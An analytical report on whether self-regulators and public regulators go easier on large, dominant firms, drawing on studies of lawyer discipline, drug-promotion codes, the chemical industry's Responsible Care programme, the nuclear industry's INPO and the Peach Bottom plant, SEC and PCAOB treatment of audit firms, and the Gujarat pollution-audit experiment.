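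Sole practitioners can still make up a large share of the lawyers investigated when the profession no longer handles discipline. Queensland, Australia, moved discipline from the bar to an independent agency in 2004, according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Attorney Discipline*. In 2017–18, about 51% of the solicitors under investigation there were sole practitioners, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Sole practitioners, boutiques and behaviour*. This is weak evidence without the share of Queensland's solicitors who work alone, but it does not support the idea that self-regulation causes the imbalance.

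### Drug companies that report each other

In Britain and Sweden, the drug industry's trade associations run bodies that enforce codes of practice on promoting medicines. Rival drug companies should be especially likely to police one another, because they can see each other's advertisements, have the expertise to spot a misleading claim, and lose sales when doctors believe it.

Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom*, counted who complained from 2004 to 2012.

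| Source of complaint | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Drug companies | 243 (26%) | 255 (28%) |
| Health professionals | 370 (40%) | 68 (7%) |
| Other individuals | 192 (21%) | 34 (4%) |
| Government medicines agency | 7 (1%) | 99 (11%) |
| The body's own monitoring | 2 (0.2%) | 430 (47%) |
| Others | 119 (13%) | 30 (3%) |
| Total | 933 | 916 |

The British body found a breach in 597 cases and the Swedish one in 536, or more than one a week in each country. Only about a quarter of complaints come from rival drug companies.

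The rules discourage companies from complaining more. A company must first try to settle with its competitor, and if it complains and loses, it pays the administrative charge. Rivals may therefore police each other more than the table shows, through private settlements. But those settlements leave no public record, and they protect customers only if the companies' interests match the customers' own.

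Rivals also missed, or ignored, a lot of serious misconduct. In Sweden, companies must send copies of much of their advertising to the industry's examiner, and 44 of the 101 cases that the Swedish bodies treated as serious began with its own monitoring. The British body was also supposed to monitor advertising routinely, yet it started only two cases that way in nine years. (It resolved another 25 advertisements informally with the companies.)

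Companies have even less reason to report practices that benefit all of them, such as entertaining doctors. In Britain, 17 of the 100 serious cases involved the rules on meetings, hospitality and sponsorship, while none of Sweden's involved comparable activities. British companies may have behaved worse, but people outside company management were also more willing to complain in Britain. The British body, which normally keeps individual complainants' names confidential, received 45 complaints from current or former industry employees. Sweden's received none and doesn't normally offer anonymity.

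Large companies did receive findings of serious misconduct. Of the 211 serious rulings the two countries' bodies made, 94 (45%) were against seven companies: Pfizer, Bayer, GlaxoSmithKline, Novo Nordisk, Novartis, AstraZeneca and Eli Lilly. All seven were among the world's 17 largest drug companies by sales in 2012. But large companies also sell and advertise more drugs, and Zetterqvist and colleagues did not calculate breach rates by firm size. Without knowing the seven companies' share of all promotion, we can't tell whether they received more or fewer serious rulings than that share would predict.

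The penalties were tiny for a company of that size. In Britain, a member that accepted a ruling paid about €3,600 per matter. In Sweden, charges usually ranged from about €4,500 for a simple offense to €15,800 for a serious one. From 2009 to 2012, total charges averaged €765,000 a year in Britain, or about 0.005% of drug sales, and €447,000 a year in Sweden, or 0.014%. At these rates, a company with €100 million in annual sales would pay about €5,100 a year in Britain or €14,000 in Sweden.

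Zetterqvist and colleagues contrast this with the United States, where the Justice Department recovered nearly $10.5 billion from whistleblower suits between January 2009 and September 2012. That was about 0.8% of prescription drug sales, almost 160 times the British share. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the American total includes money that companies had wrongly obtained from the government. Still, the European charges look too low to deter a profitable campaign. In Sweden, Bayer kept claiming that its impotence drug Levitra worked rapidly, despite three successive rulings against it.

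Britain relies more on publicity. Its industry bodies advertised serious breaches in the professional press and could audit a company, reprimand it publicly or have it suspended from the trade association. Three serious rulings included temporary suspension. Sweden's bodies could require companies to correct misleading statements but had never done so.

The drug industry's bodies also have less reason than FINRA to worry about losing money. In 2012, the British body's annual levy ranged from about €2,200 to €17,400 depending on company size, so the largest members paid only about eight times as much as the smallest. Charges for breaches also help fund the body, which gives it a modest incentive to find breaches. But a drug company, unlike a broker-dealer, can leave its self-regulator and stay in business.

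### Responsible Care and its polluters

The American chemical industry relied even less on sanctions. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a program called Responsible Care in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices, and each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of the main study of the program.

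In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used data on the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and estimated each facility's expected emissions from its size and products. They classed a facility as dirty if it emitted more than expected.

Companies that took part in 1990 were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than those that didn't. They also polluted more than comparable companies and tended to operate in more polluting parts of the industry. King and Lenox think companies had two kinds of reason to join. A large company like DuPont suffers whenever the public turns against chemicals, so it may gain from improving the industry's reputation even if others contribute nothing. A company that pollutes heavily can use membership to hide its poor record, because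 the public sees the same label on every member.

Membership did not make the dirty companies catch up. With starting pollution and size held constant, members improved more slowly relative to the rest of their sector. Starting pollution matters to the comparison because dirtier firms generally improved faster the next year, partly because they had easy reductions available and partly because a one-time accidental release doesn't usually recur. Members started out dirtier, so on that basis alone they should have improved faster than non-members.

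The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for every fixed difference between firms. That method can measure the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the program failed to speed its members up than that it slowed them down.

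Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by almost half. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points at the average non-member and by only about 2 at the average member. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to companies without the label.

Better reporting could explain part of the result. If members reported their emissions more carefully, they would look dirtier than they were, though a constant difference in reporting would not affect comparisons of the same company over time. The codes also covered more than emissions. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry defended the program by saying it had since replaced the codes with a new management system and required outside verification for a new security program. In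 the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programs need some outside threat to discipline members and an impartial check on compliance. Nuclear operators' own body had both a strict inspection system and a government agency behind it.

Larger companies reduced their total emissions faster, which King and Lenox attribute to economies of scale in controlling pollution. But when plants were measured against comparable plants, differences in size between companies had almost no connection with improvement. King and Lenox did not test whether large members improved less than small ones, so their study can't show that the program was softer on large firms. The association punished nobody, so there were no penalties to compare.

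### The cases side by side

Of the three fields, only law has an imbalance like the one in securities, and its regulators don't depend on a few big payers. That makes fee dependence a less likely explanation for the imbalance among brokers. The drug and chemical cases are about weak enforcement in general and provide almost no evidence on whether a company's size affects it.

| Regulator | Who pays | Sanctions available | Result by firm size | Was conduct controlled for? |
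|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Bar of California | Mostly lawyers, through fees | Up to disbarment | Solo practitioners disciplined more; a smaller gap remains for probation after controls | Partly, mainly through complaint history |
| British and Swedish drug industry bodies | Trade associations and companies in breach | Small charges and corrective statements; in Britain also audits, reprimands and suspension | Seven very large companies received 45% of serious rulings | No |
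| Responsible Care | Trade association | Expulsion, never used | Members larger and dirtier; large and small members not compared | Partly, by plant size, product and toxicity |
| FINRA | Member firms | Up to expulsion | More cases per representative at small firms | No |
| SEC | Government | Up to a permanent bar | More permanent bars for small-firm defendants, with similar fines | Yes, by violation and estimated harm |

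## Can a regulator discipline a dominant firm when there are only a few?

The State Bar of California can disbar a lawyer and disrupt only that lawyer's clients, and FINRA can expel a 12-person brokerage with almost as little disruption. If a regulator had only five members, expelling one would close a large part of its industry.

Suppose five equal firms share the cost of their regulator equally. If the regulator expels one, it loses 20% of its budget until it can raise the others' fees, and the other four have to grow by 25% to serve the expelled firm's customers. With 100 equal firms, the regulator would lose 1% of its budget, and the other 99 would each have to grow by about 1%. The five firms know this too, so they have little reason to fear expulsion even if the rules allow it.

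Having few firms also makes favoritism harder to detect. Suppose a regulator charges half of the violations it discovers at small firms, but only one of the five it discovers at dominant firms. This apparent leniency could be due to chance. If every violation had a 50% chance of a charge regardless of the firm's size, the regulator would charge one or none of the five about 19% of the time. If it instead charged 10 of 50 violations at dominant firms, a number that low would arise by chance less than once in 50,000 tries.

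### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) described INPO in detail in *Changing Business as Usual* because it was considering a similar body for oil companies. INPO then had 26 member utilities, with 104 reactors at 66 sites. Each utility paid according to its number of reactors, and the 2010 budget of $99 million works out to about $950,000 per reactor.

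INPO inspects each site every two years. A team has about 20 people. A third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other utilities for that inspection alone. The team spends two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and review. INPO then grades the site from 1, the best, to 5. Around 2010, about 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4.

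Inspectors look for excellence as well as compliance, and INPO discourages checklists. This probably reduces the advantage that large companies get from good lawyers, who can contest a charge that a utility broke a rule but can't do much when a group of experienced engineers thinks it runs its plant badly.

Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and reveals every site's grade. Any chief executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it at the meeting. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," one utility executive said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

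Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company through which plant owners insure one another, also charges less for plants with good grades. No utility had left INPO by 2011. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably risk losing its coverage.

INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them during its first 15 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors, has that power. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

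### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, which ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and a newer one at Limerick. Much of the story comes from a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's board in January 1988. The company's president, Austin (1988), then forwarded the letter to the NRC.

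INPO's inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later, they gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were unacceptably low, wrote again after managers reacted defensively, and met him privately in April 1986. The grade improved slightly that fall, to a 4.

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. It had confirmed reports that operators slept on duty and sometimes left the control room unattended (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*).

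Documents from the time indicate that reports to the NRC prompted the shutdown, although the National Commission credits INPO's concerns. In Pate's own account, the reports came from General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers went to the NRC after the company's managers failed to fix the problem. By then INPO had been warning the company for 27 months, and the plant had run for 15 months after getting INPO's lowest grade. The insurer presumably knew about that grade, because it had arranged in 1984 to receive INPO's evaluations.

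INPO had more influence over what happened next. Philadelphia Electric blamed the plant's staff, while Pate and a panel of advisers from the industry blamed head office. In August 1987, Pate told a committee of the board that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants hadn't changed. In the fall, INPO gave Peach Bottom another rating of 5. When Pate asked to see the company's internal investigation, the chief operating officer resisted but eventually agreed. INPO's reviewer found seven inches of interview records, containing allegations worse than what managers had admitted. One witness described finding everyone in the control room asleep.

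In his letter to the board, Pate called the operators' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while apparently nobody at head office had. He also asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the other utilities that owned part of the plant, and senior NRC officials.

Austin forwarded the letter on January 29, 1988, saying that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, after the letter had become public, according to the local campaign group TMIA. The chief executive, James Everett, soon announced that he would retire in April but stay on the board. Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) presented this as part of a change of leadership. Everett left the board that October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nation* (1988). By March 1989, the company had replaced managers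 at every level from shift manager to chief executive, and about half of the new ones came from outside.

### Why the last warning worked

Austin had a point that the letter contained little that was new. Pate had made similar complaints in 1986 without much effect. The biggest difference in 1988 was that the NRC had closed the plant and wouldn't let it reopen without a convincing plan. The shutdown reportedly cost the company $58 million in 1987. That was about 46 times the $1.25 million fine that the NRC imposed in August 1988, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) called the largest in the agency's history.

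Pate also bypassed the executives and went to the board, which could replace them. This did not harm customers or require anyone to threaten the company's existence. Even the NRC closed only one of the company's two nuclear plants. Going to the board is probably the most useful lesson here for disciplining a firm that is too important to expel.

The other utilities had good reasons to support Pate. Another serious accident could have turned the public against all of them, and most had regional monopolies, so they didn't compete with Philadelphia Electric for customers. In a more competitive industry, a firm might suspect that the rivals grading it wanted its business, or hesitate to let their engineers see its technology.

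But Philadelphia Electric was not a dominant member. With three working reactors, it would have paid about 3% of INPO's budget under the 2010 formula. The case is good evidence that an industry body can help force out the leaders of a sizable company, but weak evidence that it could do the same at a company that pays a fifth of the budget.

The NRC's own record was mixed. In June 1985, one of its inspectors saw an operator at the controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back, and in 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of errors. Yet the plant stayed open until the engineers came forward. In *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*, an NRC lawyer, Gutierrez (1987), recorded a thirdhand claim that an operator had twice had to wake an NRC inspector. The NRC eventually fined individual operators for the first time, as its chairman, Zech (1988),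 confirmed.

### The cost of secrecy

INPO keeps its grades from the public, so people living near Peach Bottom had no way of knowing that the industry's own experts had given the plant their worst grade. The usual defense of this secrecy is that utilities will be more candid with inspectors if they don't expect their mistakes to be publicized. This is plausible, especially when many of the inspectors work for other utilities.

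Because INPO keeps its grades secret, outsiders also can't check whether it favors large utilities. With the grades, a researcher could compare INPO's assessment of each plant with the NRC's and see whether INPO was relatively generous to plants owned by its largest members. This would avoid much of the selection problem because both bodies inspect every plant, whether or not anyone has complained.

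The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants with too little rigor, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The National Commission was more favorable, noting that emergency reactor shutdowns had become much less common since the 1980s and giving INPO part of the credit. INPO may well deserve it, but the NRC regulated the same plants throughout, and there are no American plants outside INPO to compare them with.

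Confidentiality let Pate increase the pressure on Peach Bottom's management in steps. He could start with the chief executive, then go to the board, and then ask for copies of the letter to go to the insurer, the co-owners and the NRC. But Austin left only after the letter became public, which suggests that private embarrassment isn't always enough. If INPO had published any grade of 5 that a utility failed to improve within six months, Peach Bottom's neighbors would have learned of the problem by mid-1986.

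### How the SEC treats the largest auditors

Auditing is even more concentrated. In 2003, the largest firms audited more than 78% of American public companies, and 99% when weighted by sales. Kedia and colleagues studied how the SEC treats these firms when one of their clients publishes false accounts. Their data covered 533 SEC cases from 1996 to 2009, when one merger and one collapse reduced the number of very large audit firms from six to four. They compared these with 603 class actions, in which investors sue as a group.

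| | Largest audit firms | Other audit firms |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in SEC cases | 414 | 119 |
| SEC also charged the auditor | 43 (10%) | 50 (42%) |
| Clients in class actions | 540 | 63 |
| Investors also sued the auditor | 103 (19%) | 18 (29%) |

The SEC was four times as likely to charge a smaller auditor as a large one. The gap remained after Kedia and colleagues controlled for the severity of the misreporting and the client's size and finances. In the class actions, the difference between large and small auditors was not statistically significant after similar controls.

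Class actions are a useful but imperfect benchmark. Investors' lawyers want defendants who can pay, so they may sue a large auditor on evidence that wouldn't persuade them to sue a small one. If large auditors were at fault less often, the lawsuits might not show it. The standard of fault also differs, because the SEC can act against a negligent auditor, while investors have to prove something closer to fraud.

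The SEC's sanctions were milder for large auditors too. Among cases heard inside the agency, 36% of those involving a large auditor led to a censure, compared with 8% of the others. The SEC issued cease-and-desist orders, which are harsher, in 21% of the large-auditor cases and 36% of the others. Kedia and colleagues combined the sanctions into a severity score from 0 to 1, and large auditors scored 0.11 lower after controls. But permanent bans on practicing before the SEC were only slightly rarer for large auditors, at 19% of cases compared with 24%. Gadinis found a much wider gap in permanent bans among brokers.

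The SEC also seems to have spared different parties in the two industries. In Gadinis's broker cases, it often charged a big firm and left its employees alone, but in 69% of the auditor cases, it charged only individuals. After controlling for other factors, it was less likely to charge a large audit firm than a small one, though this result falls just short of statistical significance. Perhaps the SEC avoids whichever charge it expects to do the most damage. A large brokerage can survive a fine, but a charge against an audit firm might drive away clients who need a trusted auditor.

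Kedia and colleagues offer several explanations that don't involve favoritism:

- Large firms may do better audits, which are easier to defend.
- They can afford better lawyers, so the SEC may charge them only when its evidence is strong.
- They may have better internal controls, so a bad audit is more likely to be one partner's fault.
- A partner banned from a small firm could simply open another, so the SEC may need to act against both the partner and the firm.

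They doubt the first explanation because large firms' clients made up 78% of the SEC's cases and 73% of all companies in their data, so those clients were no less likely than small firms' clients to be caught misreporting. However, the SEC may scrutinize big companies more closely, and big companies tend to hire big auditors, so large firms' audits could be better than the comparison implies.

### After Arthur Andersen

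In 2002, federal prosecutors charged the audit firm Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. Andersen's clients left, and the firm collapsed before the Supreme Court overturned its conviction.

Three years later, the government had evidence that another of the largest firms, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters. It decided not to indict, allegedly because it feared disrupting the audit market. That fear was reasonable, because if the big firms had been equal in size, the other four would have had to grow by 25% to replace Andersen, and the last three by another 33% to replace KPMG. Each failure makes the next one more disruptive, so the remaining firms become safer from prosecution.

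It is tempting to blame Andersen for the SEC's leniency as well, but the gap between large and small auditors was already there.

| Share of cases in which the SEC also charged the auditor | Largest audit firms | Other audit firms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2002 | 15% | 52% | 3.4 |
| From August 2002 to September 2009 | 8% | 29% | 3.7 |

The ratio barely changed, and Kedia and colleagues found no significant change after adding controls. It should have risen sharply if fear of another collapse had been the main cause. Andersen's collapse may have made prosecutors more cautious about criminal charges without having much effect on the SEC.

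Kedia and colleagues found no significant loss of clients after the SEC charged an audit firm or its partners, and the clients that did leave large firms tended to be smaller and in worse financial shape. A company that needs a large auditor has few alternatives, and may expect the others to have similar problems. But Andersen's clients fled once its survival was in doubt. In a market with so few firms, a regulator can't easily choose a charge that will make a firm lose a tenth of its clients, because the firm may lose almost none or nearly all.

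### The auditors' new regulator

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, replacing the profession's own peer reviews with public inspections. The board works under the SEC and gets most of its money from fees on listed companies and brokers, so it depends much less on the firms it disciplines than FINRA does.

Its early record nevertheless looks like that of a regulator that fears disruption. Five of the 26 disciplinary cases it brought from May 2005 to September 2009 involved the largest audit firms or their partners.

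| PCAOB cases, 2005 to 2009 | Largest audit firms | Other audit firms |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5 | 21 |
| Cases that named the firm itself | 1 | 18 |
| Firms that lost their registration | 0 | 13 |
| Cases that barred an individual | 4 | 17 |
| Cases with a fine | 3 | 0 |

A firm that loses its registration can't audit public companies, so revocation is equivalent to expulsion. The PCAOB revoked only smaller firms' registrations and imposed fines only in cases involving large firms. But five large-firm cases are too few to prove much, and these figures don't account for differences in the violations. Many small audit firms also have only one or two partners, so barring a partner may have the same effect as closing the firm. The PCAOB also barred individuals in four of the five large-firm cases, which is more telling because it shows that the regulator was willing to end careers at the largest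 firms even though it didn't expel the firms.

### What the nuclear regulator could do that the auditors' couldn't

| | Nuclear utilities | Largest audit firms |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one member's failure on the others | An accident could turn the public against all of them | They may face stricter laws, but they also gain clients |
| Outside regulator | NRC kept Peach Bottom closed for about two years | SEC and PCAOB can exclude a firm, but doing so could disrupt the whole market |
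| Sanctions short of closing the company | Closing one plant, higher insurance costs, pressure to replace executives | Fines, censures, required reforms, bans on individual partners |

The utilities had a stronger reason to police one another because an accident at one would hurt them all. When Andersen failed, its rivals picked up its clients, whereas nobody stood to gain much from another Three Mile Island. The scandals of that period did hurt the other auditors somewhat, because Congress responded by regulating all of them more strictly. But a firm that expects to gain clients from a rival's disgrace may still not try very hard to prevent it.

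The NRC also had a sanction harsher than a fine that would not destroy the company. It could close one plant and keep it closed, at a mounting loss, until management had changed. A regulator could get a similar effect on an audit firm by barring it from taking new clients until it fixed the problem. If the firm normally replaced 5% of its clients each year, a one-year ban would shrink its business by about 5% without forcing any existing client to find another auditor. Some clients might still leave for fear of worse to come, so the regulator would need to state from the start what the firm had to do to get the ban lifted.

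## Which safeguards against favouritism have been tested?

Barring an audit firm from taking new clients can work only if someone first reports the firm's violation, and an inspector who wants to please the firm can leave it out of the report. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution.

### Auditors who worked for the polluters

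In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on this system with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Normally, each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, and could switch to another the following year. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to both the factory and the regulator.

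The rules already required auditors to have scientific or engineering degrees and to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify those who filed inaccurate reports.

Low prices were a sign that many audits were not genuine. Factories under the usual arrangement paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factory managers told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, a price at which an auditor could hardly have taken all the required measurements.

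Duflo and colleagues checked the auditors' figures by having engineering colleges repeat the measurements. About 56% of the repeated readings met the legal limits, 29 percentage points less than the auditors had reported. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit, with 73% of all factories at 75% to 100% of the permitted level. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. They also found more very clean factories than the auditors had, which makes sense if auditors were writing down a passing number without measuring.

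### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 factories. The researchers chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically about ten days later.
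4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The average payment remained 45,000 rupees. An auditor with ten factories would lose 175,000 rupees, or about $3,500, by falling from the most accurate group to the least accurate.

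| | Usual arrangement | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | 240 | 233 |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at the reformed factories, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors. This suggests that the same people will behave quite differently if their incentives change, which is encouraging for anyone designing a regulator.

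Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of this came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 60 milligrams per liter, twice the legal limit of 30. The average factory in the study was so far over the limit that it would still have exceeded it after such a fall.

The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the regulator's penalties help explain why. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report, and better detection does little if the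 regulator does not punish the violations that inspectors find.

The average fall in pollution is also sensitive to a few extreme readings, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped them. They had good reason to think these readings were real, though, since the same factories had long records of violations.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they also doubted that some parts would work alone. Auditors who are paid more but never checked can keep the extra money without doing better audits. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helps auditors win business even when someone occasionally repeats their measurements.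 Random assignment won't help much if the fee is too low to cover the work.

Two findings give some evidence about the individual parts of the reform. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at the reformed factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend and the other factories. But all the reformed factories got accuracy pay at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges surprised auditors by also checking factories that had kept the usual arrangement. Auditors who had recently experienced a check then reported more accurately at these factories, which suggests that the fear of being checked matters even without a bonus.

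The experiment has some important gaps for a regulator worried about its largest members. All the factories had less than about $2 million in capital, so none was close to being a dominant firm, and the researchers did not compare large factories with small ones. The researchers also raised the money for the central fund from outside sources. If the factories had paid into it, the biggest contributors might have put pressure on whoever ran it.

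The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's benefits at $7,300 per factory and its costs at $1,300, but they consider these numbers far from definitive.

FINRA already has two of the four changes in some form. A brokerage doesn't choose its examiner, and it pays FINRA rather than the examiner. The Gujarat results support keeping that arrangement and suggest that a self-regulator would gain most by adding random checks of its examiners' work.

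### When a rating agency has more business at stake

Companies often pay the agencies that rate their bonds, much as companies in Gujarat paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

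This comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to testing whether large payers get special treatment. If an agency earns $50,000 a year from one company and $5 million from another, it has far more reason to please the second. But companies that buy many ratings may be harder to assess, so honest analysts might disagree about them more. We also can't tell from the difference between two ratings which one was right.

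Another study they cite, by Griffin and Tang, compared two teams within a single agency. The internal surveillance team judged collateralized debt obligations (securities backed by pools of debt) more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. This suggests that separating the people who make judgments from those who deal with paying customers may help, even when they share an employer and the money still comes from the industry. A self-regulator could apply this by keeping its enforcement staff out of fee negotiations.

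Reforms of credit ratings have mostly been modest. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront. Issuers could no longer withhold payment for a rating they disliked, but they could still take their next bond to another agency. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors in any market.

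### From peer review to public inspection

American audit firms lost the power to choose their inspectors when the PCAOB took over. Until then, they reviewed one another every three years in a program run by their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, studied 1,001 of these reviews from 1997 to 2003. In 914 of them, the reviewer was another audit firm, which the reviewed firm could choose. The rules barred two firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no violations. Even so, the board that oversaw the program acknowledged in 2002 that "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours" was the prevailing cynical view of it.

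Reviewers interviewed staff, read a sample of working papers and then issued an opinion, which the institute published. In the following year, firms with clean opinions gained a net 3.5% more clients, while those with serious weaknesses lost 6.8% and those with significant but less serious weaknesses lost 0.3%.

Hilary and Lennox did not find that clients were already leaving bad auditors in the year before an opinion came out. Clients also responded only to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves. They therefore seem to have learned something new from the opinions.

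The reviews could still have been lenient. Suppose that 20 of 100 audit firms do poor work, and that friendly reviewers give bad opinions to only five of them. The other 95 firms get clean opinions, and 15 of those (16%) do poor work. A client is still right to avoid the five firms with bad opinions, since all of them do poor work, but the reviewers have passed three quarters of the bad firms.

Anantharaman (2012), in *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation*, found signs of this kind of leniency by comparing peer reviews with later PCAOB inspections of the same firms. Peer review opinions tended to be more favourable than PCAOB reports when firms chose their own reviewers, or when the reviewers were likely to be connected to the firms through earlier relationships. Firms with problems to hide may have been the most likely to choose a friendly reviewer, which is a reason not to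 let firms choose.

*PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* compared PCAOB reports and peer review opinions with other signs of a bad audit, such as whether the client later had to correct its accounts. PCAOB reports distinguished good auditors from bad ones by these measures, but the study found no evidence that peer review opinions did.

That result may be compatible with the clients' reaction, though the two seem to conflict. Bad opinions could have been trustworthy and clean ones nearly uninformative, as in the example above, which would make the opinions as a whole a poor guide to quality. The PCAOB seems to have found them somewhat useful, since Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that it relied on peer review reports to target weaker firms in its first round of inspections.

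When public inspection replaced peer review, firms lost their choice of reviewer, and a regulator with legal powers took over from fellow auditors. Every auditor also had a new reason to be careful after the Enron scandal. None of these studies therefore isolates the effect of the PCAOB's compulsory fees. Anantharaman's result is most informative about the choice of reviewer, because the study compares firms that chose their reviewer with firms that didn't.

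Investors also seem to have valued the change. Clouse (2015), in *Public audit oversight may lower costs*, reports early results from a University of Chicago project suggesting that investors trust a company's figures more when a public body oversees the auditors. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2018) continued that work in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*. Investors' trust helps measure whether inspection works overall, but not whether inspectors treat large and small audit firms alike.

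One PCAOB rule requires inspections every year for auditors with more than 100 listed clients and every three years for smaller ones, according to the magazine CFO. A large firm therefore can't use its influence to get fewer inspections, and inspectors can't fill their schedules with easy visits to small firms. However, the rule doesn't control what inspectors write in their reports.

### Publishing verdicts and reasons

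Peer review also provides evidence for publishing inspectors' verdicts, because clients acted on the reviewers' opinions. Publication is useful when a regulator's own penalties are weak. But most firms in Hilary and Lennox's sample were small, with a median of 25 staff and one SEC-registered client. The researchers excluded Arthur Andersen because its review came out as the Enron scandal was beginning.

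Publicity may harm a dominant firm much less than a small one. Companies that need a very large auditor have few alternatives, and Kedia and colleagues found no significant loss of clients after SEC charges. Publishing verdicts could therefore widen the gap in deterrence between large and small firms, even while making every firm more careful.

PCAOB reports, unlike peer reviews, do not give an overall verdict on an audit firm. Clive Lennox, who studied peer reviews, told CFO that they still had value for this reason. Without a verdict, a client has to judge the auditor from a list of flawed audits, which is harder when a large firm has thousands of audits and the inspectors looked at only some of them. Many firms left the peer review program after PCAOB inspections began, according to Lennox and Pittman.

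Publishing the reasons for a decision would help outsiders check whether a regulator treats firms consistently. Suppose it fines a large firm $50,000 and a small one $100,000 for the same violation. If it explains that the large firm paid less because it reported itself and repaid its customers, outsiders can check whether other firms that did the same got the same reduction.

Published reasons would be most valuable for cases that a regulator closes without a charge, since outsiders otherwise know nothing about them. Naming a firm that has not been charged would be unfair, but the regulator could publish the type of violation, the firm's size class, the estimated harm and the reason for closing the case. The argument for this safeguard rests more on logic than on measured results. It could fail if staff, knowing that outsiders will read their reasons, copy the same safe phrases into every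 file.

### Written ranges for sanctions

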